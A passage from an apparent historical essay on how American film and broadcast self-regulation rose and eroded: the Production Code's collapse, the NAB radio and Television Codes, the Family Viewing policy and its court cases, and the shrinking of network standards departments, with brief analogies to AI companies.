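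Congress could still apply pressure. In 1955 a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency, under Estes Kefauver, questioned studio heads about violence and recommended that the industry modernise its code. The association strengthened the code's wording on brutality the following year, and Kefauver said he was pleased. On sex, however, obeying the code protected studios against a danger that was shrinking every year.

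### Television, foreign films and independent producers

Cinema attendance peaked in 1946 and, according to Digital History's *Post-War Hollywood*, halved within seven years. In *Hollywood Studio System Is Transformed*, Gomery (2023) attributes the decline more to the suburbs, which moved families far from city-centre cinemas, and to the baby boom, which kept parents at home, than to television. He points out that most of the country could not receive television until the decline was well under way. Only about a third of the nation had a set in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

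Television mattered more later, as sets spread to nine in ten homes by about 1960. Unusually for a rival, it was stricter than the cinema. Broadcasters had borrowed from the film code in writing their own, and they offered mild family entertainment for free, so studios could hardly win people back with more of the same. Lennig argues in *A History of Censorship of the American Film* that Hollywood defied its own code partly because it needed subjects that broadcasters could not show. A rival can therefore weaken other firms' standards by serving viewers who want restraint so well that those firms pursue everyone else.

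Foreign films competed with Hollywood's without being bound by the Code. In 1949 *Bicycle Thieves*, an Italian film that includes glimpses of a brothel, became the first to succeed in American cinemas without a seal. Koppes reports that foreign films rose from 19 percent of the features the major companies showed in 1946 to 43 percent in 1956.

Independent producers also caused trouble, and United Artists distributed films for many of them. The company had never owned cinemas, so it had less to lose from a quarrel over the seal. Two lawyers took over the failing company in 1951 and attracted well-known directors by financing their films and leaving them alone. One was Otto Preminger, who wanted to film his stage production of *The Moon Is Blue*. According to the film channel TCM's article *The Moon Is Blue*, he deferred his salary in return for 75 percent of the profits and complete artistic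 control, on condition that the film pass the code.

### The test cases

The characters in *The Moon Is Blue* (1953) talk constantly about seduction, but the film has no nudity and no affair, and the heroine keeps her virginity and gets a proposal. Breen refused the seal because of the film's "unacceptably light attitude towards seduction, illicit sex, chastity and virginity". United Artists dropped the requirement for a seal from Preminger's contract, left the trade association for a time and released the film anyway. The Legion of Decency condemned it, and three state boards banned it while four approved it. Some cinema chains cancelled their bookings, but others agreed to show it.

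In December United Artists advertised in Motion Picture Daily (1953) that the film had played in more than 3,300 cinemas in the United States and Canada and taken more than $8.5 million in 21 weeks. TCM gives a domestic figure of $4 million, which may be the distributor's share of the takings. Even the lower figure is 160 times the fine that United Artists had avoided by leaving.

RKO was still a member when it released *The French Line* without a seal a few months later. Breen's office had objected to Jane Russell's costume and dance. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1954) reported that the film set a house record at one St. Louis cinema, taking $57,000 in its first six days. The Legion condemned this film too, and the priest who ran its national office admitted that the condemnation had, if anything, helped the film.

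Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955) was about drug addiction, a subject the code banned outright. *Out of the Vaults* (Tatna, 2020) states that United Artists had invested a million dollars in the film, so the expected fine of $25,000 would have added 2.5 percent to the cost. The association's board upheld the refusal of a seal, but Motion Picture Daily (1955), citing United Artists, reported that New York's state censors had approved the film as submitted. The studios had adopted the code to avoid government censorship, and in this case it was stricter than the government's censors. Cinemas showed the film without a seal, it did well, and in 1956 the board ordered a review of the code.

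By then Breen had retired, and his successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, was already making concessions to films that did seek a seal. *Tea and Sympathy* was a Broadway hit about a schoolboy whose classmates think he is homosexual and whose housemaster's wife sleeps with him to reassure him. From 1953 the office told one studio after another that it could see no way to film the play. In August 1955 Shurlock approved an MGM script that dropped the word "queer" and the housemaster's own attraction to boys, and added a letter in which the wife says the affair was wrong. The script kept the classmates' suspicion that the boy is homosexual, although the code still banned any hint of homosexuality. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* cites the historian Jerold Simmons, who suspects that Shurlock compromised because a British film had just opened without a seal and Preminger's was about to. If so, competition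 weakened enforcement of the rule before the rule itself was changed.

In December 1956 the association also began to relax the Code's text, allowing films to deal with drugs, abortion and childbirth under certain conditions. The Legion could still hurt a film commercially. That month it condemned *Baby Doll*, which had a seal, and Catholic leaders threatened some cinemas with six-month boycotts for showing it. Elia Kazan, the director, wrote that the film never made a profit, though at least one writer has suggested that this was because it wasn't very good.

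The last two test cases concerned what a film with a seal could contain. *The Decline of the Code* credits *The Pawnbroker*, first shown in 1964, with defeating the ban on nudity, and *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* (1966) with breaking the taboo on vulgar language. Both received seals, so their box office is a poorer test than Preminger's of whether a film could survive without one. They do show that the association would now accommodate a serious film when it could have forced a confrontation.

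### Weighing the causes

Falling attendance gave the studios a motive, but it does not explain the timing well. Audiences began to shrink in 1947, yet by TCM's account no major studio dared to release a film without a seal until 1953. The Paramount ruling and *Burstyn* both came between those dates. Three of the seven state boards banned *The Moon Is Blue*, so state censorship was still an obstacle, but the film made a lot of money because enough cinemas would show it. This suggests that the Paramount ruling's effect on cinemas mattered more at first. *Burstyn* probably did more in the following decade, as the boards closed and studios had less to gain from obeying the Code.

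Gomery considers the Paramount ruling almost irrelevant to the studios' decline, because shrinking audiences were already forcing the big chains to break up. He may be right, and the code might then have collapsed a few years later without the ruling. But it would have collapsed for much the same reason, that the companies bound by it no longer controlled the best cinemas.

Public taste was also changing. In 1957 the Legion added a category for films acceptable for adults, which let it approve subjects it would once have objected to. The Legion sold no tickets, so competition for an audience is unlikely to explain the change. But taste tends to change gradually, and the studios' defiance began rather suddenly, so taste alone probably doesn't explain it. I think changing taste made a film without a seal worth trying, and the studios' loss of their cinemas made it possible to sell one.

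### What the code had kept off the screen

Many of the code's rules deserved to be abolished. The code banned any "sex relationship between the white and black races", a rule that Lennig says the studios included to satisfy the South. It also banned homosexuality, which it called "sex perversion". Breen used his position to protect people in authority as well. He saw nothing sinister in rejecting films that showed dishonest police or a villainous senator, and he once suggested that RKO replace the word "capitalist" in a script with "lunatic".

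Erosion can be an improvement, since American films might have waited longer to deal honestly with addiction, race or sex if competition had not weakened the code. But competition did not remove the worst rules first. A comedy about virginity succeeded without the code's approval in 1953, and a film about drugs did so in 1955. In 1956 the association dropped the ban on interracial romance but kept the one on homosexuality, even though most of the big studios had wanted *Tea and Sympathy*. As late as 1959, Shurlock said that a film could present any subject except homosexuality, provided it had a suitable moral conflict.

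Some critics think the restrictions made films better. Koppes observes that Hollywood's golden age coincided with the code, and Maltby notes that most critics prefer *His Girl Friday* to the original. But the studios were also rich in those years and had the best writers under contract, so the timing is weak evidence that the code improved films. Lennig despised the code but also disliked what replaced it, complaining that by around 1970 producers were adding sex and violence to good scripts because they thought young audiences expected it.

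### Ratings in place of prohibition

The code was written on the assumption that every film must be fit for anyone who might walk into a cinema. Britain and France already sorted films by age, and Hollywood discussed doing the same in the 1950s, but cinema owners objected that they would lose customers. By the late 1960s the courts were allowing adults to see almost anything, but laws protecting minors remained in force. Lennig explains that the industry feared a wave of local prosecutions and new censorship laws, so the threat of regulation again moved the studios to act.

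In 1966 the association, under its new president, Jack Valenti, loosened the code and began labelling some films "suggested for mature audiences". In November 1968 it replaced the code with four ratings: G for everyone, M for mature audiences, R for films that younger people could see only with an adult, and X for films that they could not see. By the early 1970s the age limit for R and X was seventeen. A studio could now put nearly anything in a film if it gave up part of the audience. Some AI companies have since copied this approach with age-gated chatbots.

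In practice few studios were willing. *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019) cites estimates that an R rating cut attendance by 20 percent and an X by 50 percent. Some newspapers refused advertisements for X-rated films, and some cinemas would not show them. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* draws on Renold's three months as an intern on the ratings board in 1971, when several veterans of Breen's old office worked there. The board rated 107 films in that time, and studios cut 48 of them to get a milder rating. It gave an X to six films from major studios, and only *The Decameron* kept that rating. Board members also read scripts in advance and listed what studios would have to remove, much as Breen had done.

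Studios now competed to get strong material into a less restrictive category. Columbia persuaded the board's chairman to change *The Last Picture Show* from X to R, and MGM won a milder rating for *Ryan's Daughter* on appeal, both without cuts. Renold found the board stricter with cheap independent films than with expensive ones whose failure could hurt a major studio.

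## The Television Code: self-regulation under threat of government action

The film studios enforced their code through the cinemas they owned. American broadcasters had no similar point of control, because each station broadcast directly into people's homes. But every station needed a federal licence, and the National Association of Broadcasters wrote its codes mainly when its members feared what the government might do with those licences.

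### Radio codes before television

The association first tried self-regulation when the government briefly lost its power over the airwaves. In July 1926, after a court decision had undermined the Commerce Department's control of frequencies, the Attorney General advised that the government could not regulate broadcasting. Stations moved to whatever wavelength they liked, and 102 new stations had opened by December. In New York and Chicago, which had about 40 stations each, listeners often heard only babble, and sales of radio sets fell sharply. The association asked all 536 stations to sign a "certificate of promise" to keep to the wavelengths and hours the department had assigned them, but only 150 signed.

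In *Broadcast Self-Regulation*, a history of the association's codes, MacCarthy (1995) argues that the industry could easily have drawn up a workable plan but could not have enforced it. Some stations would have had to leave the air for the others to be heard, and none had a reason to volunteer. Order returned only after Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in February 1927 and gave it power over licences. Voluntary promises failed even though almost every broadcaster stood to gain from clear signals, so they were unlikely to hold where the shared benefit was less obvious.

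The new commission soon made clear that it would consider a station's programmes when awarding licences. The association responded with codes in 1928 and 1929. The second banned commercials between 7 and 11 p.m., but it had no penalties, fewer than half of all stations belonged to the association, and broadcasters largely ignored it. In 1933 President Roosevelt's recovery programme made a set of the industry's trade rules legally binding on every station. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement two years later, and stations largely ignored the voluntary code that followed.

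Enforcement began in 1939. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had by then replaced the radio commission, and after the uproar over Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, its chairman warned the industry, "If you can't police yourself, someone else will do it for you." The association's new code barred stations from selling time for controversial opinions and had a committee to apply it. Father Coughlin, a priest with a national following, bought time from stations across the country. As the committee prepared to act against him, fewer and fewer stations would sell to him, and he was off the air within about a year.

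The government also helped end this period of enforcement. In 1945 the FCC ruled that stations should sell time for controversial views. The association changed its rule to match and announced that the whole code was now only a guide.

### The Television Code and its seal

In May 1951 Senator William Benton proposed an eleven-member citizens' advisory board that would report every year to Congress and the public on how well broadcasters served them. The association had already set up a committee in April to consider a television code, but the committee began drafting in July, after Benton had introduced his bill. The code, which took effect in March 1952, urged stations to show educational and cultural programmes. Stations were not to make violence or illicit sex look attractive, or to show them so often that a child would think them more common than they were.

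Stations that subscribed could display the association's Seal of Good Practice, though viewers barely noticed it. A review board handled complaints, and a station could lose the seal for "continuing, willful or gross" violations if two-thirds of the association's television directors agreed. About 63 percent of stations subscribed in 1967. In a later antitrust case, *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, federal judge Greene (1982) put the figure at just over 65 percent in 1978, but these stations accounted for about 85 percent of viewing.

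The association spent about $770,000 a year on enforcement. Its staff examined a station's programme logs for one or two five-day periods a year, which would catch a station that ran too many commercials every day but could easily miss one that did so only at Christmas.

Losing the seal may have mattered more to advertisers than to viewers. In the association's 1965 survey, many advertisers wanted to know whether a station subscribed, and some preferred stations that did. The networks also expected commercials to comply, so a national advertiser that ignored the code could lose access to them. This leverage resembled the studios' control of first-run cinemas, although it worked better for commercials than for programmes. The association emphasised the code's influence to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering rules on advertising to children, but told the antitrust court that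 the code was voluntary. Greene rejected that claim, partly because the official who ran the enforcement staff had testified that the mere threat of expulsion made stations comply.

### Advertising time and cigarettes

The code allowed stations affiliated with a network 9.5 minutes of commercials an hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times. Stations largely kept to these limits while the FCC used them in renewing licences. In 1963 the commission proposed to make the limits compulsory for every station. Broadcasters objected, because a station that needed the money could leave a voluntary code, and the House passed a bill to stop the commission. The FCC dropped the proposal but for a time used the limits as a guideline for which renewals its staff could approve on their own. So even a station that didn't care about the seal could expect less trouble over its licence if it stayed within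 the limits.

Minutes are also easy to count, which meets one of Campbell's conditions.

The limits may also have made money for broadcasters. If every station sells less time, advertisers have to bid more for what remains. In a 1963 memo, the code's staff saw "obvious revenue opportunities for all" in a proposed cut in prime-time advertising. The association's officials swore that the limits were meant only to spare viewers, and Greene left the question for a trial that never took place. If the limits raised prices, stations had a shared financial reason to want them, although each could still have earned more by quietly exceeding them.

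In the 1960s, as evidence of smoking's harms accumulated, cigarette commercials supplied a tenth of all broadcast advertising revenue, so restricting them would only have lost the industry money. MacCarthy concludes that this revenue kept the National Association of Broadcasters from restricting the commercials through its code, and suggests that its failure to act may be why Congress banned them entirely. Broadcasters challenged the ban in court and lost in 1971.

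The cigarette case shows a limit to what a regulatory threat can do. If the government threatens only to impose a rule that an industry could have adopted itself, the industry loses nothing by waiting and keeps the revenue in the meantime. Acting early makes financial sense when a milder rule is likely to prevent a harsher one. Suppose a ban would cost stations 10 percent of their revenue and has an even chance of passing, for an expected loss of 5 percent. A voluntary rule that cost 3 percent and cut the chance of a ban to one in ten would reduce the expected loss to 3.7 percent. Broadcasters might have gained from such a compromise, but they would have had to accept a definite loss of income to reduce the risk of a larger one.

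### How the networks came to adopt Family Viewing

Congress had held hearings on television violence since 1954. In 1972 the Surgeon General told a Senate hearing that the link between television violence and real violence was strong enough to justify action. In 1974 the House Appropriations Committee, which helped set the FCC's budget, complained that it had raised the subject five years in a row. It ordered the FCC to report by the end of the year on what the agency was doing to protect children, and mentioned the possibility of "punitive action".

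The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, believed that government had no proper role in deciding what programmes contained and doubted that formal rules would be constitutional, so he put pressure on broadcasters instead. *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976), a federal judge's opinion in the lawsuit that writers and producers later brought, gives the fullest account and draws on weeks of testimony and the networks' internal memos. In October 1974 Wiley warned in a speech that if self-regulation failed, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it". In November he summoned the heads of the three networks and asked them to keep programmes unsuitable for children until after 9 p.m. He also suggested at the meeting that the commission might add questions about sex and violence to stations' licence renewal forms.

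Arthur Taylor, the president of CBS, agreed there was a problem but would not act alone. His preferences matched the payoffs in the two-broadcaster game. CBS had once replaced children's programmes that critics disliked with more wholesome ones, and independent stations had picked up the rejected shows and taken the audience. Taylor believed this would happen again unless somebody could enforce a rule on CBS's competitors, and he wanted the association to do it.

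NBC already opened its evenings with family programmes, but its executives were reluctant to promise this in public. One of them, David Adams, said the concern was "committing to it in perpetuity", since tastes might change and the network might want to change with them. He came to favour a promise because he thought a common policy would be better for NBC than "driving the matter to regulatory action". ABC, which would have had to change its schedule the most, announced a family hour on 8 January 1975, after CBS had asked the association for a rule and NBC had issued its own policy.

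ABC and NBC still did not want the association to decide whether their programmes complied. A meeting of the code's review board on 7 January ended in shouting over two shows, CBS's comedy *All in the Family* and ABC's police drama *The Rookies*. ABC's representative said his network would not move *The Rookies* unless CBS moved *All in the Family*. Two days later Wiley asked the association to decide before his report to Congress, now due in mid-February. On 4 February the board voted to add the policy to the code and make the association the final judge of compliance. ABC and NBC both voted in favour.

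The association's television directors approved the policy in April. Richard Jencks, a CBS vice president, wrote to colleagues that a substantial majority would have opposed it in a secret ballot. He testified more cautiously under oath that most would probably not have wanted the policy if the government, the public and the networks had not already committed themselves.

Ferguson found that Wiley's threats were an "indispensable cause" of the policy, which neither the networks nor the association would have adopted without them. The evidence for this is strong, though Taylor's own worry about violence also mattered, as did public anger over *Born Innocent*, a film shown in the early evening. Taylor needed the threats because they persuaded his competitors to accept a restraint he did not dare adopt alone.

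### Family Viewing on the air

From the autumn of 1975, the Television Code barred subscribers from showing entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" in the first hour of the networks' prime-time entertainment or the hour before it. In the East this meant 7 to 9 p.m. An occasional exception could run with a warning. Independent stations saw the policy as an attack by the networks, which could keep showing rough programmes from 4 to 6 p.m. while the independents had to clean up their most valuable hours. The independents won an exemption for some programmes they had already contracted to show.

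The association had no definition of a family programme, and the director of its enforcement staff proposed to proceed by trial and error. In one early case, he allowed an ABC film to include the words "hell" and "damn" but warned the network that the review board would probably prefer not to have such words in those hours.

CBS moved *All in the Family* to 9 p.m. and said it wanted a stronger Monday schedule, but Ferguson did not believe this. A CBS executive had privately predicted that the board would rule against the show, and had asked rhetorically whether the network could really ignore the code. The move was a large concession to a station association whose formal penalty was the loss of a seal, and it suggests that the association had more power when its members knew the FCC was watching.

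The networks' own reviewers also became stricter with producers. The producer of the police comedy *Barney Miller* sometimes finished an episode, which cost $130,000 to $140,000, after the network had told him not to, then waited to learn whether it would be shown. In every such case that producers described at the trial, the network gave way. But producers also abandoned themes and cut dialogue before anyone could object, so counting network refusals would understate the policy's effect.

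There is little evidence that Family Viewing reduced violence overall. In March 1977 the communications researcher George Gerbner told a House subcommittee that his latest survey had found more violence in every category of network programming, including the family hours (MPR, 1977). By then a court had barred the association from enforcing the policy, so his finding is a poor test of what the policy could do when enforced.

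Pressure on advertisers had a clearer effect. A coalition of parents, doctors and campaigners used Gerbner's index to identify companies that advertised during violent programmes, then threatened to boycott them. Advertisers adopted new guidelines, and in the 1977–78 season the networks cancelled their weaker action shows and added no new ones. According to MacCarthy, the coalition then declared victory and turned to other matters, and action shows returned in the mid-1980s.

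### The Writers Guild ruling and its reversal

Writers, directors, actors and producers had sued in October 1975. In November 1976 Ferguson ruled that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by threatening broadcasters, and that the networks had violated it by giving in to those threats and by agreeing to let the association decide for individual stations. Any broadcaster could still choose to keep the family hour, but the association could no longer enforce it, and the networks could not agree among themselves to follow it. The government could still make programming suggestions or use formal procedures to adopt a rule, though the Constitution might limit that rule.

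The ruling exposed a problem with relying on regulatory threats. An industry with money at stake may ignore a vague warning, but a warning explicit enough to change its behavior can turn the industry's rule into unlawful government censorship.

An appeals court overturned the decision in 1979 because it thought the FCC should have considered the matter first, but it did not decide whether Wiley had coerced anyone. In September 1983 the FCC found that he had not, and that the networks had acted voluntarily. This conclusion deserves less weight than Ferguson's, since the commission was judging its own former chairman. It also came too late to help the association, which had already abandoned its code.

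### The antitrust suit

In June 1979 the Justice Department sued the association over its advertising rules, arguing that competitors had agreed to restrict the supply of commercial time and so raised its price. In March 1982 Greene decided only part of the case, striking down a rule against advertising more than one product in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. Under the rule, a company with two products had to buy a full minute even if 30 seconds was enough, and the extra 30 seconds could cost well over $100,000 on a popular network programme. The rule was hardest on small firms that wanted to introduce a second product but could not afford another commercial.

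He ordered a trial over the limits on minutes and interruptions. The association argued that these limits served the public, but he held that such a benefit would be irrelevant under antitrust law, because only Congress could decide that another goal mattered more than competition.

The association settled before trial. The *Final Judgment* (1982), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered in November, contained no admission of wrongdoing but barred the association from enforcing or even recommending its advertising limits. In January 1983 the association abandoned the entire code, including programme standards that the suit had not challenged.

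MacCarthy attributes the decline of code-writing in the 1980s partly to the court cases, partly to broadcasters' growing belief that they deserved full freedom of speech, and partly to an FCC less interested in regulating. The FCC's reduced interest probably helps explain why the association gave up more than the settlement required. Broadcasters now had much less need of a code to protect them from the government, and having one put them at risk of lawsuits.

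### Children's commercials after the code

During the antitrust case, the association expected that ending the limits would lead to either a substantial increase in commercials or regulation by the FCC. The Justice Department thought that stations would hold back for fear of losing viewers, especially as cable and videotape gave people more choice. Children's programmes offer a partial test of these predictions. In 1974 the FCC had decided against setting its own limit on advertising to children because it considered the code's limit of 9.5 minutes an hour sufficient.

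Commercials in the networks' children's programmes rose from about 8 minutes an hour in 1983 to 10 minutes 5 seconds in 1990, exceeding the old limit. Congress then set legal limits in the Children's Television Act of 1990, at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. Both were above the networks' average, so the law was better suited to preventing a further rise than to reversing the earlier one.

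The association's prediction was closer to what happened, but the end of its code may not have caused the increase. In 1983 the networks were well below the 9.5-minute limit, so the limit alone cannot explain why they stopped at eight minutes. The FCC also dropped its general guideline on commercial time in 1984. If networks had stayed well within the limit to avoid trouble with the FCC, they would then have lost their reason for caution even if the code had survived.

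Competition could have had the same effect. Cable channels and independent stations were attracting children, and a network that earned less from each minute of advertising might have sold more minutes to make up for it. New owners who wanted higher profits could also have added minutes. Figures for only two years cannot show whether advertising rose suddenly when the code ended or gradually as these other pressures grew.

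Greene had suggested measuring the code's effect by comparing subscribers with stations outside the code. If both groups showed the same number of commercials, something other than the code was probably limiting that number. Because the case was settled, neither side had to present this evidence. The comparison would have been less useful for measuring the code's effect on the networks, because all three belonged to the association and there was no comparable network outside the code.

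### The antitrust exemption for standards on violence

When Senator Paul Simon asked the networks in the late 1980s why they had no joint standards on violence, their representatives told him antitrust law prevented them from meeting to write any. At the end of 1990 Congress gave broadcasters, cable companies and programme makers a three-year exemption for this purpose. The Justice Department advised in 1993 that they could continue to cooperate without the exemption, so the networks may have overestimated the legal obstacle, or exaggerated it because it suited them.

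The association had issued new principles on violence in June 1990, shortly before the exemption passed. They repeated much of the old code but left interpretation and enforcement to each station. ABC, CBS and NBC adopted more detailed joint standards in December 1992, but each network still judged its own programmes. The critic Tom Shales called the schedule for the following May "Murder Month". That May was one of the "sweeps", the periods when audience measurements help to set local advertising rates.

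Congress responded with more threats. One bill would have banned violent programmes during hours when many children were watching, and another would have required television sets to include a chip that let parents block them. The networks promised warnings for parents, but Simon wanted an independent group to monitor programmes as well, and in August 1993 he raised the possibility of a law requiring one. In February 1994 the four broadcast networks, now including Fox, agreed to an annual assessment of their programmes, and cable companies agreed to appoint an outside monitor. Simon promised to oppose legislation for the time being. Shales found the May 1994 sweeps less violent than those of the year before. This is one critic's impression, but the joint standards were in place during both sweeps, while the threat of legislation had grown considerably between them.

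## Network censors: standards departments inside the companies

When the National Association of Broadcasters abandoned its Television Code in 1983, ABC, CBS and NBC still had their own censors. A network's standards department could keep a programme off the air, whereas the association could only take away a station's seal. But the department's staff worked for the company whose programmes they judged, which could overrule or dismiss them.

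### From continuity acceptance to the quiz scandals

Radio networks called this work "continuity acceptance", continuity being the trade's word for a script. NBC had a written code and a system for applying it by 1934, according to *They Keep the Standards High*, an article in Radio Age, the house magazine of NBC's parent company, RCA. In the early 1950s its reviewers had to decide, for example, whether a flour company could show the American flag as a cake decoration and whether a sponsor could offer Bibles to listeners who sent in money and a box top. Stockton Helffrich, who ran the department, had 14 people in New York and others in five other cities. By 1957 he had a staff of 35, according to a magazine profile by Gross (1957).

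These reviewers looked mainly for material that might offend, so they were little help in the late 1950s, when the networks faced a scandal over producers of popular quiz shows who had secretly given contestants the answers. NBC's president, Robert Kintner, told a House subcommittee in 1959 that cheating on a quiz show should be a federal crime. Time's *The Ultimate Responsibility* quotes subcommittee member Peter Mack, who got the impression that Kintner felt "in the clear" if a producer or advertising agency was at fault.

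"Something has to be done before it's done to us," CBS president Frank Stanton said in Time's *Television on the Brink*. But he would not give an outside body control over what his network broadcast, and Television Digest (1959) reported that ABC's leaders agreed with him. The networks enlarged their own standards departments instead. ABC created a new post to oversee standards and in 1960 gave it to Alfred Schneider, a lawyer who stayed for thirty years. As with the Television Code, the threat of regulation led to stricter self-regulation, but this time each company kept complete control of it.

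### From story outline to finished episode

A standards department reviewed an episode several times. *An analysis of the effects of controls imposed on the production environment* (Cassell, 1976) traces this process on *The Senator*, a political drama Universal made for NBC in the 1970–71 season. Cassell interviewed people on both sides and compared their accounts with scripts and memos.

The idea for the series went first to Herminio Traviesas, the vice president in charge of standards, because a drama about government was bound to be controversial. He approved it on condition that it showed more than one side of an issue. An editor in his department, Jean Messerschmidt, then received each story outline at the same time as NBC's programme executives. She read the full script and sent Universal a list of changes. In July 1970, for example, she asked the producers to invent names for a school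 and a foundation, remove "hell", "damn it" and "God", and keep a struggle with a gunman free of brutality. Universal revised the script and sent it back for her approval, and she later watched a rough cut of the episode.

That script needed one revision, but another needed four. By the time Messerschmidt approved the second script, the crew had filmed a character saying "go to hell". She agreed to wait for the rough cut before deciding whether to allow the line, and warned the producer that there was at least an even chance he would have to remove it.

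Written rules had little influence on such decisions. Traviesas told Cassell that NBC's code was so out of date that he was ashamed of it, but that he couldn't spare a month to rewrite it. His editors relied on experience and what he called a "gut reaction". Much of NBC's standard was therefore unwritten and depended on the editors' judgement, so the network could weaken it by losing those editors, even without changing the code.

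The department also influenced scripts it never saw. David Rintels, one of the writers, complained to a Senate subcommittee about censorship on the series. Messerschmidt couldn't recall rejecting any of its stories and suspected that Universal had never submitted the ones Rintels meant. Traviesas urged producers to take their ideas to NBC before giving up on them, but he rarely spoke to writers, and producers told them the network would say no. Cassell concluded that NBC controlled the series more through the producers' sense of what it would accept than through written orders.

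Commercials made up much of the workload. *Standards and Practices* puts the number at more than 50,000 a year, or roughly 200 every working day, in about 70 product categories. In the early 1970s the Federal Trade Commission pressed the networks to accept advertisements that named a competitor, and the departments had to set up something like a court to settle disputes between advertisers. By the mid-1980s at least a quarter of commercials made such comparisons.

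### How Helffrich bargained with producers

Helffrich liked to find a way to keep a scene. One of his hardest cases was NBC's production of *Salome*, the Richard Strauss opera in which the heroine removes seven veils as she dances. According to Gross's *Coronet* profile, reprinted in Radio Age, he told the producers to put the performer in a flesh-coloured leotard and point the camera at her neck, so that viewers could see she was wearing something under the veils. After that, he said, "you can go to town." The producers kept the dance, and NBC could explain the precaution to anyone who complained.

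Helffrich made a similar bargain over Elvis Presley, whose appearance on Milton Berle's show had brought NBC many angry letters. When Steve Allen wanted to book him, Helffrich agreed as long as the cameras showed less of Presley's pelvis.

In other cases he refused. He cut ninety seconds of a Caesarean operation from the drama *Medic* over the producers' protests. He also kept five films about a Scotland Yard detective out of the early evening because children might be watching. When NBC moved the series to a later hour, he released four but held back the fifth because it explained a supposedly perfect crime too well. RCA chose to reprint these stories, so they presumably show its censor at his most reasonable.

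Schneider's memoir, *The Gatekeeper*, describes how he nearly came to blows with Danny Arnold, the creator of *Barney Miller*, after refusing to allow "hell" and "damn". Arnold threw him off the set. Schneider could refuse a word, but Arnold had the advantage once he had finished an episode, because ABC needed one to broadcast that week.

### Whom the censors answered to

At NBC around 1970, programme executives could argue with the censors but had no authority over them. A producer who disagreed with an editor could appeal to the editor's superior, Jack Petry, and then to Traviesas. Traviesas reported to the corporation's vice president for public relations, who reported to the corporation's president. "The president of the network has nothing to do with me," he told Cassell. He knew that some of his decisions on commercials cost NBC money, and said this reporting line relieved him of some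 of the pressure. Like NBC's censors, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which helped to shape how ChatGPT responds, was part of the company that sold the product.

Traviesas was independent of the sales staff but not of the company's interests. Schneider described his job similarly in Harvard Law School's *Two new books offer different views on what America watches*. He had to help ABC succeed by keeping programmes on the air in a form that advertisers would support, while remembering that "you had a license at stake". He also called himself a guardian of the public interest. The two roles were compatible as long as stations and advertisers shared the public's concerns.

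Most of the licences at risk belonged to affiliated stations, which carried a network's programmes but had their own owners. These stations could refuse to show a programme, and Traviesas took their managers' complaints more seriously than viewers' letters. In 1977 a few ABC affiliates announced they would not carry the sexual comedy *Soap*, and some advertisers pulled out, according to Time's *The Man with the Golden Gut*. ABC went ahead, but Schneider's department removed some material, including a scene in which women discussed sex.

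Fear of losing broadcast licences also made networks more timid about politics in drama. The Fairness Doctrine, an FCC policy, required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. Traviesas could not name a case of the commission applying it to a drama, but he treated the possibility as a reason for caution. An NBC programme executive told Cassell that he would never allow an entertainment series to tell a completely anti-war or pro-war story about Vietnam. Viewers might well have been better off with such stories, so a strict department did not always serve the public.

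Individual advertisers had lost much of their power by then. When Chevrolet sponsored the western *Bonanza*, NBC did not film a script the company disliked. By the end of its run, the show had 18 advertisers, and none had a veto. Traviesas said that if one of them objected to an episode, he might move its commercial to another programme and leave the episode unchanged.

The networks' hold on a mass audience was therefore their strongest reason for caution. *They Keep the Standards High* describes Helffrich's aim as making programmes acceptable to "the widest possible majority". Some concessions had no drawback for the network. When a mother asked, for her son's sake, that television stop calling its fools Melvin, Helffrich passed her request to every NBC producer and director.

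Audience size soon stopped being the only figure that mattered. Television Academy's *Censorship* explains that in the early 1970s ratings companies began to break down each programme's audience by age, education and income. Advertisers particularly wanted young, educated viewers with money to spend, whose tastes were often looser than their parents'. This change in how the networks measured engagement altered which viewers the censors needed to satisfy. CBS's *All in the Family* brought sex and bigotry into comedy, and "damn" and "hell" became more common, while the standards departments were close to their largest size and cable was still a minor rival.

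### The cuts of the late 1980s

All three networks came under new control in the mid-1980s. Capital Cities bought ABC, General Electric bought RCA, which owned NBC, and Laurence Tisch, the chairman of Loews, took over CBS. CBS had borrowed heavily to fend off an earlier takeover attempt, and its broadcasting earnings had fallen by 12 percent in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *CBS Plans to Cut Work Force at Broadcast Unit* (1986) reported a CBS vice president's suggestion that the network could spend less on checking programmes such as *Murder, She Wrote*, which seldom caused problems of taste. Time's *The Big Boys' Blues* reported that by the autumn of 1988 the three networks had laid off about 3,500 people in two years.

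NBC reduced its standards staff more than its rivals did, even though its profits held up while theirs fell. Falling revenue therefore does not explain its cuts. The trade magazine Channels (1990) reported that NBC's president, Robert Wright, had publicly expressed surprise that the company still had censors and questioned their purpose in the age of cable. Other networks may have cut standards staff because they needed the money, but NBC's management seems to have doubted that the job was worth doing.

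Published accounts of the size of the cuts seem to conflict. Time's *Where Are the Censors?* (autumn 1988) put the peak at 75 to 80 people per network in the 1970s and gave much smaller numbers for 1988. According to Christianity Today (1989), CBS and NBC had eliminated their departments.

| Source | ABC | CBS | NBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, autumn 1988 | 35–40 | fewer than 30 | fewer than 30 |
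| Christianity Today, March 1989 | 40 | department eliminated | department eliminated |
| Channels, May 1990 | about 32 | 31 | 15, after a low of 4 |

CBS and NBC still had standards departments in early 1989. CBS put Beth Bressan in charge of its department in February, and NBC merged its own with community relations in March, the month Christianity Today published its article. But NBC's department had at one point shrunk to four people, which is consistent with Time's "fewer than 30" and would have looked very like abolition to an outsider. Christianity Today was right that CBS and NBC had handed much of the censors' work to programme executives, which was the more important change.

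The networks divided the work differently. ABC's censors still read every script of every series, though they skipped most rehearsals. CBS's censors checked the first five episodes of a new series and then left the rest to the programme executive. NBC's read every script of difficult series such as *L.A. Law* but relied on programme executives for safe ones such as *The Cosby Show*. All three networks still reviewed every film, children's programme and commercial.

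By 1990 the departments employed 78 people in total. That was about a third of the peak figure reported in Time, or about half of the lower figure in Channels, just over 150. The figures may cover different jobs, since some staff only cleared commercials.

### Did the cuts cause looser programmes?

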